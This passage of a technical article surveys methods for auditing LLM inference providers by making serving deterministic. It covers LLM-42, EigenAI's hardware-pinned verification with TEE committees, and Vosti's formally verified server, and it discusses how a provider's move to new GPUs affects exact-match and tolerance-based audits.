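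5. It replaces the cached intermediate results with those of the checking pass and continues from there.

If the fast run wrote "since it was raining" and the checking pass gives "because" as the first word instead, the server keeps "because" and regenerates the words after it.

Checking 256 tokens at a time uses the GPU efficiently, but a mismatch near the beginning wastes nearly all of them. In one test, the server had to generate 46% extra tokens. Checking 32 at a time reduced this to 7% but uses the GPU poorly. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight.

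With one deterministic request among eleven, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with the normal 931. When every request needed determinism, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. The current version briefly pauses all requests during a check and cannot reuse cached text between the turns of a conversation.

Letting customers choose determinism per request is a weakness for an audit. They choose it with a setting in the request, so an auditor who used that setting would stand out unless many customers did too. The provider would therefore have to apply the method to all its traffic, which would lose much of the method's speed advantage.

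The server would also have to commit to the logits from the checking pass, because the fast run's logits still vary. To reproduce the committed logits, an auditor would have to repeat the server's fixed-size checks, using a GPU and kernels that add in the same order. Processing the whole answer in one parallel pass would not work, because LLM-42 adds numbers in a different order for prompts than for generated tokens.

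### Pinning the hardware

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that fixes nearly everything that could affect the numbers a model computes. Each request specifies the software package by its hash, along with the GPU type, driver version, decoding settings and seed. The service uses a modified version of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, with kernels that add numbers in a fixed tree-shaped order.

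The provider signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and posts it with an encrypted copy of both. Anyone can challenge the output until a deadline. If someone does, a committee of verifiers reruns the request inside TEEs, which receive the decryption key only after they attest their software. Each verifier votes on whether its output matches the provider's byte for byte. The provider passes if at least two thirds vote that it does, and otherwise loses part of its deposit.

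This is much simpler than a dispute in Yao and colleagues' TAO, where the two sides have to narrow their disagreement to one operation. Even one honest verifier would notice a false answer, but punishment depends on a committee vote, so an honest provider could lose money if more than a third of the committee voted against it. The design assumes that at least two thirds of the verifiers, weighted by their deposits, are honest.

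Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines, in 10,000 total runs, and all the hashes matched. The outputs also stayed the same when the team varied the batch size by 20% and ran other programs on the GPUs at the same time. The special kernels increased the time per answer by only 1.8%. The team measured this with batches of eight requests, so the slowdown in a busy commercial service could be quite different.

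Under an exact-match rule, a provider could lose its deposit because of a bad memory chip. Faulty memory caused mismatches during testing, so EigenAI now requires providers to turn on error correction.

When Alves and colleagues compared an A100 with an H100, none of the outputs matched, though the logits differed by only about one ten-millionth. EigenAI therefore needs a separate group of verifiers for each GPU type. A verifier with a different GPU type cannot check an answer even approximately, because a hash does not show how far apart two results are.

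### A machine-checked proof

Matching outputs in a test do not show that every future run will match. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the first precise definition of what a deterministic server should guarantee. If the model, number formats, software and hardware platform are fixed, and two requests have the same prompt and initial sampler state (including the seed), the server must produce bitwise-identical logits at every position both runs reach.

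They tested vLLM and SGLang against this definition on one H200. The table gives the number of matching comparisons for Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. The first column of results covers changes to the batch, and the second covers prompts processed in pieces of different sizes. The third compares generating an answer token by token with reading the same answer in parallel, and the last compares cached text with freshly processed text. FA3 and Triton are two implementations of attention.

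| Software | Batch | Pieces | Generate or read | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
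| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

The results for Llama-3.1-8B were much better. Both vLLM versions and SGLang with FA3 matched every time, but SGLang with Triton matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generating and reading. Those comparisons matter most to an auditor who wants to check a finished answer in one fast parallel pass. With SGLang and Triton, the auditor's logits would differ from an honest server's at nearly every token.

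One cause of the mismatches is that some layers in Gemma use only a window of recent tokens. Whether FA3 applies the window depends on the length of the longest text in the batch, and this also affects how it divides up the sums. One customer's long document can therefore change the logits of everyone else in the batch. Qin and colleagues say such mismatches are not necessarily bugs, since the existing modes may be good enough for their intended uses.

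Their own server, Vosti, selects its kernels at startup and never changes them in response to the load. It reuses cached results only after comparing the actual tokens, so two texts that happen to have the same hash cannot cause a mix-up. The proof has two parts:

- Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust, covers the scheduling and the cache. This part shows that a request's logits depend only on its own tokens, provided that each kernel always gives the same result for the same input.
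- A separate analyser establishes that condition for the kernels. It pairs up the operations in two different runs and uses Z3, an automatic logic solver, to check that the relevant operations have equal inputs and happen in the same order.

The first part works by induction. If every value in the cache equals what a fresh run would have computed, the next step produces the same logits as a fresh run, and the values it adds to the cache also match. The cache starts empty, so this holds at every step.

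The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and needed 65,000 lines of proof, which a 64-core server can check in under a minute. Vosti also passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the default modes of both programs.

The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. Vosti so far runs only on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, so it cannot run Kimi K2 or most of the largest open models. The guarantee also holds only for a fixed setup, so an auditor with a different GPU type, compiler version or kernel configuration may get different bits.

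### A provider that changes its GPUs

Suppose a provider serves an open model on A100 cards and gradually replaces them with H100s. It keeps the same weights and BF16 arithmetic.

Under exact equality, answers from the new H100s fail every comparison with an A100. The provider has to register the H100 setup before using it, and each commitment has to name the setup that produced the answer. The auditor needs both types of card until the audit period for the last A100 answers ends. An auditor with only A100s cannot tell an honest H100 answer from one with FP8 rounding, because neither matches. However, Cankaya found identical results on the H100 and the newer H200, so an auditor might be able to check one with the other.

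The move is even harder if the model is closed. The audit would have to run in an enclave on the same type of card, so the ordinary Intel processor in Guo and colleagues' prototype would not be enough. A cryptographic proof would have to reproduce the card's floating-point rounding exactly, unless the provider switched to an integer model.

With a tolerance, the auditor can keep its FP32 reference and its existing machine. The provider repeats the setup run on the H100s, and the auditor changes the thresholds if the distances for honest runs have shifted.

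Accepting a wider range of honest results can let more deviations go undetected. Karvonen and colleagues missed a small temperature change in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest machines included A100s, but could detect it within a few thousand tokens when the server and the checker had the same setup. They expect statistical checks to remain necessary wherever providers use several GPU types and their own kernels. This seems right for a large commercial service, while requiring exact equality is more practical for an open model on one or two standard setups.

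The meaning of an exact match also depends on the setup the provider registered. If the registered H100 setup includes an FP8 cache, a rerun will reproduce the cache's rounding exactly and the audit will pass. A rerun also reproduces any deterministic bug. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a server that always returns zeros.

The auditor therefore has to compare each new setup with the FP32 reference, using a tolerance, before accepting it. This comparison is needed only once per setup and can use thousands of answers, so the auditor can detect much smaller shifts than a single answer would reveal. After that, the auditor can require every audited answer to match the registered setup exactly.
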